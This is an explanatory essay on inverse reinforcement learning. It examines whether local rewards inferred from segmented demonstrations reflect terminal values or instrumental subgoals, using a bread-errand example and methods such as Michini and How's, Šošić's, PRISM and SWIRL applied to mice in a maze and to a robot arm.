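# Do rewards inferred from segments of behaviour show what a person ultimately values, or only the steps toward it?

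## Rewards, values and goals: what the question asks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function gives each situation a number for how good it is in itself. IRL is useful because people can often show what they want done when they cannot write it down as a formula. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list applications that include forecasting taxi drivers' routes and teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert operator's flights.

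Classical inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods fit a single reward function to a whole set of demonstrations. Some later methods divide a demonstration into segments and fit a separate, much simpler reward to each, often just for reaching a particular place. These local rewards can describe the behaviour compactly, but they may or may not describe what the person wanted for its own sake, rather than only the steps the person took toward it.

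Suppose a person leaves home without cash, walks to a cash machine, then to a bakery that takes only cash, then home. An observer records the walk and runs a segmenting method on it, which returns three subgoals: the cash machine, the bakery and home. Almost everyone would be confident that the person doesn't value the cash machine for its own sake, but that confidence comes from long experience with people and money, not from anything in the record.

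### Reward and value

Most IRL methods describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. On the errand, the state must therefore include what the walker is carrying as well as where they are. Standing at home with empty pockets and standing at home with a loaf are different states. If the model treated these as the same state, a walker with one fixed action per state would bring the loaf home and then set off for the cash machine again.

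A policy is the walker's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The reward R(s) is a number for how good it is to be in state s, leaving aside whatever comes afterwards. The value function puts back what the reward leaves out. For a given policy, the value of a state is the total reward the person can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

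V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

Suppose γ is 0.9, each leg of the errand takes one step, and the person cares only about having bread at home, which carries a reward of 10 and ends the errand. Arriving home with the loaf then has a value of 10, standing in the bakery with the loaf 9, standing at the machine with the cash 8.1, and standing at home before setting out 7.29. The cash machine has a reward of zero but a value of 8.1, and most of the trouble with local rewards comes from this difference.

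Actions have values too. The action value, or Q-value, is what the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V is the value under the best policy. Leaving home for the cash machine has a Q-value of 7.29. Heading straight for the bakery, only to turn back for cash, comes to 6.56, and so does dawdling at home for a step.

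Real people do not always take the best action, so many methods assume a softmax choice rule, under which better actions are exponentially likelier:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

with the sum over every action b open to the person. The coefficient β sets how reliably the best action wins. At β = 0 the walker picks among the three options at random. At β = 1 the cash machine gets 51% of the choices, and at β = 5 it gets 95%. Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, use this rule and treat β as the demonstrator's confidence in the best action.

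IRL runs the reasoning backwards. The observer knows how actions change the world, has a list of states and the actions taken in them, and looks for a reward function that makes the list probable. In the Bayesian form, which also weighs how plausible each reward function was beforehand,

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π π(a | s, R)

where the product runs over the recorded steps. The reward affects the probability of the record only by way of the Q-values, each of which already adds up everything the person expects to follow. People choose by value, and the observer wants to get back to reward.

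### Means and ends

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something a person wants because it leads to something else. *Desire* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same distinction between intrinsic and instrumental desires, and treats the origin of instrumental desires as fairly easy to explain. On its account, a person who wants one thing and comes to believe that another would make it more likely comes to want the second thing too. This new desire is stronger when the original desire is stronger and when the means seems more useful.

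Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, describes a shopping trip much like the errand above. Someone wants chocolate, so they want to get to the supermarket, so they want to get into the car, so they pocket the car keys. When they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they take the keys out again. Yudkowsky describes instrumental values as "desirable strictly conditional on their anticipated consequences". In a second example, a sister with pneumonia survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. With a utility of 1 on her survival and 0 on her death, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin does not appear in the utility function and matters only because it raises her chance of survival. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would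 stop wanting to give it, without any change in what they ultimately cared about.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) applies the distinction to Markov decision processes. The reward function expresses the person's terminal goals, and a pure means is a state with high value but no reward of its own. In the paper's example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice is the same either way. An assistant that assumed the first would cook vegetables more often, while one that assumed the second would look for a healthier ice cream.

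According to *terminal vs instrumental*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, terminal value is usually local, meaning that one can assess it at a single event without looking ahead. Instrumental value depends on the event's future, and adding it up across a chain of events counts the same good several times. In the errand example, the values at the cash machine, the bakery and home sum to 27.1, but the morning contains only one loaf, worth 10. Anyone who treated those three values as rewards would count nearly three times as much terminal value as there is.

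The mapping is precise enough to use as a test. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applies it to language models, using 20 small two-step processes that each have two starting states and two end states. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If a value function computed from rewards on the end states alone comes close to the utilities a model gives to the states, the paper counts the model as valuing some states instrumentally. However, the design fixes in advance which states may carry reward, and working that out is most of the problem for someone observing the errand.

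Not everything a person wants is clearly either an end or a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a father who desires his child's welfare both for the child's own sake and because worry would keep him awake. An MDP can easily represent this, since a state can carry some reward and also lead to more. A walker who enjoys the square where the cash machine stands gets a small reward there on top of the value of the cash. The encyclopedia also describes realizer desires, in which the thing wanted is an instance of the end rather than a cause of it. Someone who wants a leisurely morning out may want to linger in the bakery because lingering there is part of such a morning. A reward function can only assign the bakery a number, and we can't tell from that number whether the bakery matters in itself or as one of many places that would have served.

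Whether something is an end in this sense also depends on the person. Marklund and colleagues mention the evolutionary explanation of the desire for food, in which the desire appears hardwired even though food affects genetic fitness only indirectly. Food is a means to fitness in that explanation, but a person eating breakfast may well want it as an end. The question about local rewards concerns what the person wants.

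### Three readings of one walk

At least three accounts of the errand fit what the observer saw.

The person may like every stop, enjoying the square, the smell of the bakery and being back at their own table. Each stop might then give them a reward of 3, only once, when they finish what they went there to do.

The person may instead value only the bread. In that case, being home with the loaf has the whole reward of 10, and the rest of the walk is only a means of getting there.

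Alternatively, the person's wants may change during the walk. They leave home wanting only to reach the cash machine. Once there, they want only to reach the bakery, and after that only to get home. *Subjective functions* (2025) formally describes an agent like this, which selects its own reward function as it goes instead of having a fixed one. In the simplest case, the reward function specifies a single goal state. The paper acknowledges that such an agent may keep pursuing a goal that has turned out badly.

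The numbers below use the same discount factor as before. Where a person's wants change, the numbers are those that apply on the way to each stop, assuming the person does not look ahead to the next want.

| Stop | Likes every stop: reward, value | Only the bread matters: reward, value | Wants change: reward, value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | 3, 8.13 | 0, 8.1 | 10, 10 |
| Bakery | 3, 5.7 | 0, 9 | 10, 10 |
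| Home with bread | 3, 3 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

The best route is the same in every column. The value at the cash machine is also nearly the same for the person who likes every stop and the person who cares only about bread, although only the first gets a reward there. This is a small example of non-identifiability, where different rewards predict the same behaviour.

Someone on an errand to buy bread may turn their attention first to the cash machine and then to the bakery. If they choose each target in order to get the bread, their plan changes but their wants don't, even though in ordinary speech they "want" each one in turn. This case belongs with the reading on which only the bread matters. Their wants would change only if, while walking to the cash machine, they wanted it but not for the sake of the bread.

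### Predicting a person and knowing what they want

It is easy to confuse whether a local reward predicts what a person does with whether it identifies what they want for its own sake. A subgoal at the cash machine predicts the first leg of the walk very well on all three readings, but if only the bread matters, the person does not want to reach the cash machine for its own sake.

Papers on segmentation mostly justify it by how well it predicts behaviour. Šošić and colleagues start from the premise that even a single trajectory "can be explained more efficiently locally", which is a claim about describing behaviour compactly, and they use the resulting model to predict behaviour in situations the demonstrator has not yet faced. One of their results is evidence against treating good predictions as confirmation of the demonstrator's goals, although their references to "intentions" and "goals"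 can easily suggest that reading. Their method predicted better than the baselines even in tests where the subgoal assumption was false because the demonstrator's true reward was spread over many states. In those tests, the subgoals predicted behaviour well despite describing the reward poorly.

The usual ways of scoring IRL methods also don't show whether a learned reward is what a person ultimately values or only a step toward it. Arora and Doshi reject comparing the learned reward directly with the true one, because rescaling a reward function or adding a constant to it leaves the best policy unchanged. They prefer to measure the difference in how well the learned policy and the demonstrator's policy perform under the true reward, which they call inverse learning error. Another common score is the percentage of demonstrated actions that the learned policy reproduces. A method could credit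 our walker with a liking for cash machines, rewarded once per visit, and so produce a policy that walks from machine to bakery to home. Because both scores measure behaviour, and this policy behaves correctly in this town, it would have zero inverse learning error and reproduce every action.

Forecasting taxi routes doesn't require knowing why the drivers go where they go. Whether a reward reflects a person's goal or only the steps toward it starts to matter when the reward is used in a world that works differently from the one in which the person acted. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) argue that the main reason to infer rewards is that they can in principle transfer to new conditions, while a policy copied from behaviour is tied to the conditions under which the learner copied it. If a cash-only bakery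 starts taking cards, a person who wants only bread will walk straight there. A robot that has learned to treat the stop at the cash machine as rewarding in itself may go on making the detour, and so would a person who liked every stop.

Researchers could interpret the subgoals that a segmenting method returns in three ways. The first view is that they are the goals the person has at the time, so a sequence of local rewards can accurately describe someone whose wants shift and who has no single underlying goal. The second is that they are steps toward one lasting goal, so the observer still has to find the reward that made the steps valuable. The third is that subgoals are enough for practical purposes, because a machine that assigns value to the places a person values will do roughly what the person would have done. Marklund and colleagues consider a hypothesis close to the third view, that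 treating instrumental goals as terminal is "not so bad", and argue that it is false in certain environments.

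## How local rewards are inferred from segmented demonstrations

All three views start from a list of subgoals. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) describes an algorithm that produces such lists, and Šošić and colleagues later based their own method on it.

Michini and How divided up demonstrations for a practical reason. A single reward function that explains a complicated task is usually complicated itself, so the search covers a very large space, and testing each candidate means solving the whole MDP again. Grouping the recorded actions avoids this, but the record doesn't show which actions belong together or how many groups there are. "Nonparametric" in the paper's title means that nobody has to fix the number of groups in advance.

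### A simple reward for each group

The reward for a group is a positive constant c at one state, the subgoal g, and zero everywhere else:

R_g(s) = c if s = g, and 0 otherwise

A subgoal can also be a set of states that share a feature, such as every square with a cash machine. Once the algorithm has solved the MDP for a subgoal, the softmax choice rule gives the probability of each action for someone heading to it.

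The prior over groupings is the Chinese restaurant process (CRP), named for customers who enter a restaurant one at a time and either join an occupied table or start a new one. Here the customers are recorded actions and the tables are groups. If n actions already have a group, and nⱼ of them are in group j, the next action joins group j with probability nⱼ/(n + η) and starts a new group with probability η/(n + η). Larger groups are therefore more likely to gain members, and a small η keeps the number of groups down.

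Putting these pieces together gives the joint probability of the recorded actions a, the group assignments z and the subgoals g, given the recorded states s:

P(a, z, g | s) = P(z) × Π P(gⱼ) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, subgoal of i's group)

The first term is the CRP prior. The second is a product over groups of the prior probability of each subgoal's location, which Michini and How spread evenly over the states the demonstrator visited. The third is a product over recorded actions that measures how well each action suits its group's subgoal. Adding a group usually improves the fit but lowers the two prior terms.

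While the walker is heading for the cash machine, the calculation leaves out everything that comes after the machine. The formula treats each stop as if it were the only goal of the leg leading to it, as in the column of the earlier table where the person's wants change. This makes the calculation simple, but Michini and How offer no evidence that people choose this way.

### Finding groups and subgoals together

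The observer has to infer both how the actions are grouped and what subgoal each group has. Knowing either would make the other easy to find. There are far too many groupings to check one by one, since even nine actions can be grouped in 21,147 ways.

Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, which changes one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. The algorithm first solves the MDP once for every visited state and stores the results. It then puts all the actions in a single group with a randomly drawn subgoal and sweeps through the data repeatedly. In each sweep, it redraws every group's subgoal given that group's actions, then every action's group given the current subgoals. Over many sweeps, each combination of groups and subgoals appears with a frequency close to its posterior probability, and Michini and How report the most frequent one.

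The rule for reassigning an action i is

P(i joins group j) ∝ nⱼ × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ)

where nⱼ now counts the other actions in the group. For a new group, η takes the place of nⱼ, and the algorithm draws a subgoal from the prior.

Here is one such update on the errand, with invented numbers. Suppose home, the cash machine and the bakery lie on a circular street, three steps apart, and the walker goes round it once in nine steps. The observer's map leaves out what the walker is carrying. At each place the walker can go on, turn back or stay put. For any subgoal, the best of these three actions has probability 0.8 and each of the other two has probability 0.1.

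Partway through the sampling, step 4, the first step away from the cash machine, is wrongly in the cash machine's group. The algorithm removes it and works out where to put it. We set η to 1 and suppose the subgoal drawn for a possible new group is a corner between home and the machine.

| Group's subgoal | Other steps in the group | Probability of step 4 | Product | Chance of receiving step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
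| Cash machine | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13% |
| Bakery | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 70% |
| Home | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13% |
| New group at the corner | 1 (the value of η) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4% |

Home gets only 0.1 because the shortest way there from the machine is back along the first leg. The bakery's group is the smallest of the existing three, but the step fits it so much better that the algorithm usually picks it. The choice is a random draw from the last column, so the mistake may remain after this sweep and be corrected in a later one.

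Suppose step 4 joins the bakery's group. In the next sweep, the algorithm reconsiders that group's subgoal. For each of the nine places on the street, it multiplies the probabilities of the group's three steps. (Michini and How print a sum here, but their joint probability implies a product, which Šošić and colleagues use.) The bakery scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The corner just before it scores 0.064, because the last step goes past that corner. The corner just after the bakery also scores 0.512, because all three steps lead toward it too. A recorded pause at the counter would break the tie, because staying put has probability 0.8 if the subgoal is the bakery and 0.1 if it is the corner beyond.

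### Three subgoals and a loop

Michini and How tested the algorithm on simulated 20-by-20 grids with walls. The demonstrator could move in eight directions or stay put, and a move went in the chosen direction 70% of the time. They scored each method by counting the demonstrated actions that its learned policy got wrong.

In one test the demonstrator headed for three squares in turn, choosing the next only after reaching the current one. The average number of errors over 25 runs reached its minimum after roughly 40 sweeps, and the most probable subgoals were the three correct squares. Even after 100 sweeps, some actions had no settled group because it was unclear which subgoal they served.

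Another test used five demonstrations of a loop, in which the demonstrator left a starting square, visited three others and came back. Michini and How compared their algorithm with three established methods that fit a single reward function to all the data. None of the three converged. The new algorithm did about as well as before, whether it used single states or features as subgoals. The most probable subgoals were the four correct squares. In a separate timing comparison, the new algorithm took 15.3 seconds to prepare, compared with about half a second for the others, but each sweep then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.16 to 3.27 seconds for each of their iterations.

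The errand is also a loop, and a reward function defined on squares alone gives the demonstrator no reason to leave the starting square at the beginning and stop there at the end. Michini and How acknowledge that a single reward function could explain the loop if it were more complex and included temporal elements, so the failure of the single-reward methods does not rule out a single reward. For the errand, including the cash and the loaf in the state would be enough, as in the earlier model.

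In the simulation, the demonstrator really pursued four rewards in turn, because Michini and How programmed it to. With a person, the same failure could instead mean that the observer's map leaves something out.

### What the word "subgoal" leaves open

Michini and How write that their simple rewards are "interpreted intuitively as subgoals". They don't say whether the demonstrator wants a subgoal for its own sake, and their algorithm doesn't depend on the answer. They suggest using the subgoals to tell which states are important and which are "just transitory", but a state can be important to someone who doesn't value it for its own sake, as a cash machine is to someone who needs cash. Arora and Doshi are a little more guarded in their survey, describing the segments as "presumed to represent subtasks".

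In one proposed use, the subgoals seem more like means than ends. Michini and How suggest turning each subgoal into an option, a policy with its own starting and stopping conditions that a reinforcement learning agent can use as part of a longer plan. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, tried the approach on real vehicles. A person moved a disabled quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, through the air by hand. The algorithm reduced the movement to four subgoals, and an autonomous quadrotor then flew the route using them as waypoints. When the person traced a square, the subgoals fell at its four corners.

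It would be odd to say that the person wanted the quadrotor to be at those corners for its own sake. But the corners aren't quite means either, since passing through them is part of flying a square, just as lingering in the bakery can be part of a leisurely morning. The autonomous quadrotor could fly the route without anyone deciding whether the corners were ends or means. Michini also notes that more than one reward function can explain a given demonstration, although the thesis still presents reward learning as a way to infer the demonstrator's objective.

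### Taking account of place and time

Most of the faults that Šošić and colleagues found in this algorithm arise because the CRP is exchangeable, which here means that the prior probability of a grouping depends only on the sizes of the groups. A division of the nine steps into three groups of three has the same prior probability whether each group is one leg of the errand or a random selection of steps. The softmax term accounts for where the walker is, but only one step at a time.

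This makes it hard to tell a mistake from a change of aim. Suppose the walker takes a wrong turn on the way to the bakery and corrects it at the next corner. The wrong turn produces only one step in the new direction, whereas a change of aim would usually produce a run of them. Because the CRP ignores the order of the steps, the algorithm may assign the stray step to a subgoal in that direction or open a new group for it.

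The same property makes the algorithm poor at predicting what the person would do somewhere new. With three steps in each of the errand's groups and η at 1, the prior gives each existing subgoal a probability of 0.3 and a new one 0.1, wherever the person is in town. Under this prior, a walker one door from the bakery is no more likely to be heading there than one on their own doorstep. Michini and How proposed a rule for choosing a subgoal at a new state, but Šošić and colleagues show that the state doesn't affect the choice. Following the subgoals in the order of the demonstration avoids this problem, but it doesn't work for demonstrations that don't line up in time or for records without timestamps.

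Šošić and colleagues also object to the softmax rule because its choice probabilities depend on the size of the reward. In the earlier errand example at β = 1, doubling the reward for bread would raise the probability of choosing the cash machine from 51% to 68%, even though the task would be no easier and the best route would be the same.

A more serious problem for anyone interested in goals is that the rule favours certain places because of the layout of the environment. For a short path leading straight up a grid, it gave high probability to subgoals in the upper corners and along the top edge, although nothing in the path singled them out. Walls make those squares hard to leave, so a demonstrator heading for one of them would spend a lot of time there, which inflates the Q-values. According to Šošić and colleagues, the same can happen at states that a person must pass through to get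 from one region to another. A doorway could therefore look like a subgoal partly because there is no other way through, even though it is clearly just a means of getting somewhere else.

Their remedy is to rescale the Q-values at each state before applying the softmax rule:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − lowest Q at s) / (highest Q at s − lowest Q at s)

The best action now always scores 1 and the worst 0, so multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the scores. Šošić and colleagues say the rescaling also reduces the pull of corners and edges, but they don't claim that it eliminates the effect.

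To group items, Šošić and colleagues replace the CRP with a distance-dependent version. Each item links either to itself, with a fixed weight, or to another item, with a weight that decreases with the distance between them. Items joined by a chain of links form a group. They apply this method in two ways.

In the temporal version, the items are recorded steps, and the distance between two steps is the time between them. If the weight halves with each step of distance, step 5 of the errand is four times as likely to link to step 4 as to step 2. A stray step therefore tends to be grouped with its neighbours, while a long run of steps in a new direction can still form its own group. This version also allows the walker to head for different subgoals from the same place at different times.

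In the spatial version, the items are places, and the distance from one to another is the average number of steps the journey takes. Each place has one subgoal for the whole demonstration, and places the demonstrator never visited can take theirs from nearby places. The model can therefore make reasonable predictions for new places, but it is less suited to tasks where the same place needs different subgoals at different times. On the circular street, for instance, home would need one subgoal at the start of the walk and another at the end.

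Šošić and colleagues compared the spatial version with the original algorithm on randomly generated MDPs with 100 states and ten actions. When only a few states carried reward, both clearly beat methods that didn't use subgoals. As more states carried reward, the spatial version held up much better than the original, even when the researchers extended the original by giving each state the subgoal of the nearest demonstrated step after inference had finished. This is good evidence that the algorithm should use location while it forms the groups rather than afterwards.

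Šošić and colleagues tested the temporal version on eight recordings of a robotic arm that a person had guided by hand. As a standard for comparison, they divided the recordings into segments themselves and placed the correct subgoal at the end of each. The temporal version's error in locating the subgoals was on average more than 70% lower than the original's, and in most cases it was about a centimetre, the width of one grid cell. The researchers describe their own division as somewhat subjective around the switching points. The experiment measures how closely the algorithm's division of the movement matches theirs, not what the person guiding the arm wanted.

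Šošić and colleagues also ran both versions on Michini and How's three-subgoal data. The temporal version described three phases, each with its own policy, while the spatial version described one fixed policy for the whole grid. They call these "two alternative interpretations of the same behavior".

In explaining when each version is appropriate, Šošić and colleagues see only two plausible reasons why a rational, fully informed person would act differently in the same state at different times, if the world works the same way throughout. Either the person's reward function has changed, or their decisions depend on something missing from the observer's description of the state, such as the cash in the walker's pocket. To an observer who can't see the cash, a walker with one fixed goal looks like one whose goals change, and the temporal version will fit both equally well. Šošić and colleagues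 often refer to "time-varying intentions", but by their own account a good fit from this version doesn't show that the person's wants have changed.

### Other ways of dividing the record

Other methods differ mainly in what they treat as a unit with its own reward. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, keep each demonstration whole and sort demonstrations into clusters. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each demonstration is to belong to each cluster and refitting each cluster's reward function, with the maximum number of clusters fixed beforehand. They tested it with a maximum of five clusters on 12 paths across a small grid, five from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. It found two distinct policies and three duplicates. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse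 Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a prior that lets the number of reward functions grow with the data. Methods like these might separate a morning spent buying bread from one spent posting letters, but they would give the whole errand one reward function, with no separate one for the cash machine.

In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) look for transitions that recur across several demonstrations of the same task, divide the task at those transitions and learn a reward function for each part. Šošić and colleagues cite this work as an example of expanding the state to include a memory of the last goal visited. On the errand, such a memory would serve much the same purpose as recording the cash and the loaf.

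Other methods use hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved label marks which reward function is active at each step and the next label depends on the current one. According to Šošić and colleagues, Surana and Srivastava developed such a model to infer policies from the segments of a demonstration, and Ranchod and colleagues extended it so that different demonstrations could share skills, though this required considerable computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) lets the chance of switching depend on observable conditions as well as the current label. If the reward function never switches within a demonstration, the model reduces to the clustering method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues.

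Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on the routes of 59 Singapore taxis that all had the same origin and destination. It learned one reward function with a heavy penalty for being far from the destination and another with large rewards for driving along two particular roads. The researchers describe these as the intentions to drive directly to the destination and to make a detour. Drivers were more likely to stay in the detour state when traffic was slow. Since every taxi ended up in the same place, the detour seems to have been another way of getting there, even though the method gives it its own reward function.

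This literature can use the word "intention" loosely, as an example earlier in the same paper shows. A driver taking the highway to a food centre for lunch switches to another route when an electronic toll comes into force. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a change of intention, although the driver still wants lunch.

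## The view that local rewards are the goals a person has at the time

Eating lunch, unlike changing route, ends the driver's hunger, and another want then takes its place. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, give the example of a mouse that rushes toward the smell of food when hungry and looks for a quiet place to rest once it has eaten. Resting is not a step toward eating, and the mouse can rest without having eaten. If a segmenting method inferred one reward at the food and the next at the resting place, the natural reading would be that the mouse wanted each for its own sake at the time.

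Cases like this are the best argument for treating local rewards as the goals a person has at the time. Eating and resting both serve survival, but as with food and genetic fitness, that explains why mice want to eat and rest without implying a further want. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, follow earlier work in naming fatigue, satiation and curiosity as reasons why an animal's goals may change. If goals do change, a single reward fitted to the whole record mixes wants that the animal never had at the same time. When Zhu and colleagues simulated a traveller who alternated between heading for a destination and giving up, the single reward function they fitted produced a policy somewhere between the two.

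### A hidden intention at every step

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, turn this view into an algorithm called PRISM. Like the hidden Markov models mentioned earlier, it gives each step a hidden label z, here called the intention, and the researchers choose the number of intentions, K, beforehand. The demonstrator picks each action by the softmax rule, using Q-values that come from the active reward alone:

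Q_z(s, a) = r_z(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q_z(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The same z appears on both sides, so the walker plans as if the current want would last forever, much as in Michini and How's method.

PRISM finds the labels and the rewards by expectation-maximization (EM), alternating between estimating and refitting as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' clustering method does, but for single steps. A recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the trajectory from one step to the next, gives each intention k a weight f_k. The algorithm combines this weight with how well the intention explains the action:

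P(zᵢ = k) = f_k π_k(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σ f_j π_j(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where the sum runs over all K intentions. Suppose the walker has just left the cash machine in the direction of the bakery, and the network gives the machine a weight of 0.6 and the bakery 0.4. As in the circular street example, the step has probability 0.1 for someone heading to the machine and 0.8 for someone heading to the bakery. The products are 0.06 and 0.32, so the bakery gets 84% of the step and the machine 16%.

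In the second half of the loop, the algorithm trains the network to bring its weights closer to these percentages. It then refits both reward functions, counting the step as 0.84 of an observation for the bakery and 0.16 for the machine. Refitting is fast because the differences between Q-values can be calculated directly from a softmax policy. With β = 1, an action eight times as likely as another has a Q-value higher by ln 8, or about 2.08, and solving a set of linear equations then gives the reward. Sheng and colleagues prove that fitting the network and each reward separately involves no approximation.

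Two earlier methods estimate each intention's reward in much the same way, also as if that intention would last forever, but they model switching differently. In hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the method of Zhu and colleagues, the chance of each next intention depends only on the current one, so in the model a mouse that has drunk ten times is no more likely to stop seeking water than a mouse that has drunk once. In Ke and colleagues' method, SWIRL (short for "switching inverse reinforcement learning"), the chance of switching also depends on the animal's location, and each reward can depend on the last few places the animal visited. Longer histories quickly require much more computation, since two-place histories in a maze of 127 places already give 16,129 combinations.

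PRISM's network can learn how much of the past to use. Sheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated traveller whose chance of giving up rose by 15 percentage points with every barrier it met, up to 90%. The inferred switches followed the hidden count of barriers, and PRISM recovered the giving-up behaviour more accurately than HIQL did.

### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

All three methods have the same main test, an experiment reported in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Ten mice, which had gone without water for up to a day, each spent seven hours in the dark with free access to a maze of 127 nodes (63 junctions and 64 dead ends). A port at one dead end gave a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. Food was in the home cage, outside the maze. All ten mice found the port, and after about ten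 drinks they could reach it efficiently from the entrance.

Like Ke and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues divided the records into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. They set the number of intentions, K, to three, partly because more intentions added little to the fit. The policy for the intention they call water led along the main corridor to the water port, and the policy for home led back to the entrance. The policy for exploration had no single target and spread over the outer parts of the maze. SWIRL had found the same three intentions. Zhu and colleagues call the two intentions found by HIQL "thirsty" and "tired". "Thirsty" was dominant early in the trajectories, and "tired" gradually took over.

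Sheng and colleagues compared the methods by held-out log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each action in trajectories not used to fit it. PRISM scored −0.65, SWIRL −0.73, and a single reward function based on place −0.87. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 52%, 48% and 42% for the action the mouse took.

Some of PRISM's advantage over SWIRL in this experiment may come from having extra information. At each step, the input to PRISM's network includes the action that the model is scored on predicting, so the network can give more weight to intentions that fit that action. SWIRL weights the intentions using earlier steps only.

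Exploration is the intention that best fits the view that local rewards are ends. Rosenberg and colleagues found that thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and that after a drink they went on to explore about 90% of the time. A second group had free water in the cage and none in the maze, yet spent 95% of their maze time exploring, so they can't have been exploring only because they needed water. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that patrolling is rewarding in itself, although they also presume that it helps a mouse discover new resources and threats.

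The water intention is less clear. Its reward is at the port, but a thirsty mouse presumably goes there for the water, as our walker goes to the cash machine for cash. The home intention has the same problem, since a mouse may go home to eat.

SWIRL's exploration reward also seems to reflect something other than what the mouse wants. For a mouse already at the port, it gives leaving a reward of 1.0 and staying only 0.4. Ke and colleagues connect this to the 90-second wait, which makes staying pointless. That is a good explanation of why mice leave, but it depends on the consequences of leaving. A mouse that cared only about water would also leave once it had learned that the port stays dry for a while, even if it found nothing rewarding about leaving itself. The model's states record where the mouse has been but not whether the port is ready, so a fact about the port ends up in the reward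 function.

Ke and colleagues also fitted five intentions to recordings of mice in an empty arena and compared the inferred rewards with dopamine measured in the brain. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.40 for two intentions and between 0.04 and 0.27 for the other three. This suggests that some local rewards correspond to something in the mouse's brain. However, dopamine neurons also respond to cues that merely predict a reward, so the correlations can't show that the mouse wanted these rewards for their own sake.

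It is also uncertain whether an animal's wants change all at once. Zhu and colleagues conclude that discrete switches describe behaviour better than smooth changes do, because HIQL predicted the mice's behaviour better than a method with smoothly varying rewards. But in their simulations HIQL also did better when both methods were limited to one intention, so that neither could switch. Part of its advantage therefore comes from fitting rewards better. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) instead describes behaviour as a changing mixture of components, several of which can be active together. If wants work like that, they still change over time, but giving each segment a single goal describes them only roughly.

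### The same algorithm on a robot arm

Sheng and colleagues also ran PRISM on BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm to handle objects. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions, and set K to four. PRISM divided the recordings into stretches, which they named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The boundaries between stretches were sharp and consistent across objects and settings.

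These are phases of one task. A person moving a cup with a robot arm closes the gripper to lift the cup, and lifts the cup to put it somewhere else. "Approach or depart" is especially hard to understand as a goal, since it covers both moving toward the target and moving away from it, and "idle" covers minor adjustments. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that goal switching occurs here too, and write that the reward maps reveal which objective the agent "was pursuing at each moment".

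Like the shopper with the car keys, an operator who heard that the cup should stay where it was would presumably stop reaching for it, even if one could say that the operator did want to grasp it for a second or two.

Zhu and colleagues report a similar case. Nine thirsty mice chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the working side changed whenever a mouse was doing well. HIQL found three intentions. In "exploitation", the mice stayed with a spout that had just worked and left one that hadn't, and they were right 86% of the time. In "disengaged", they stayed after a success but chose at random after a failure, and were right 64% of the time. In "exploration", they switched sides whatever had happened, and were right 56% of the time. At least exploitation and exploration look like different ways of getting water, and Zhu and colleagues call all three "strategies".

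PRISM uses the same equations for the mice and the robot arm, but the intentions it infers seem to correspond to separate drives in the mice and to stages of a single job in the robot arm. We can't tell from the word "intention" which of the two we have.

### One reward over place and thirst

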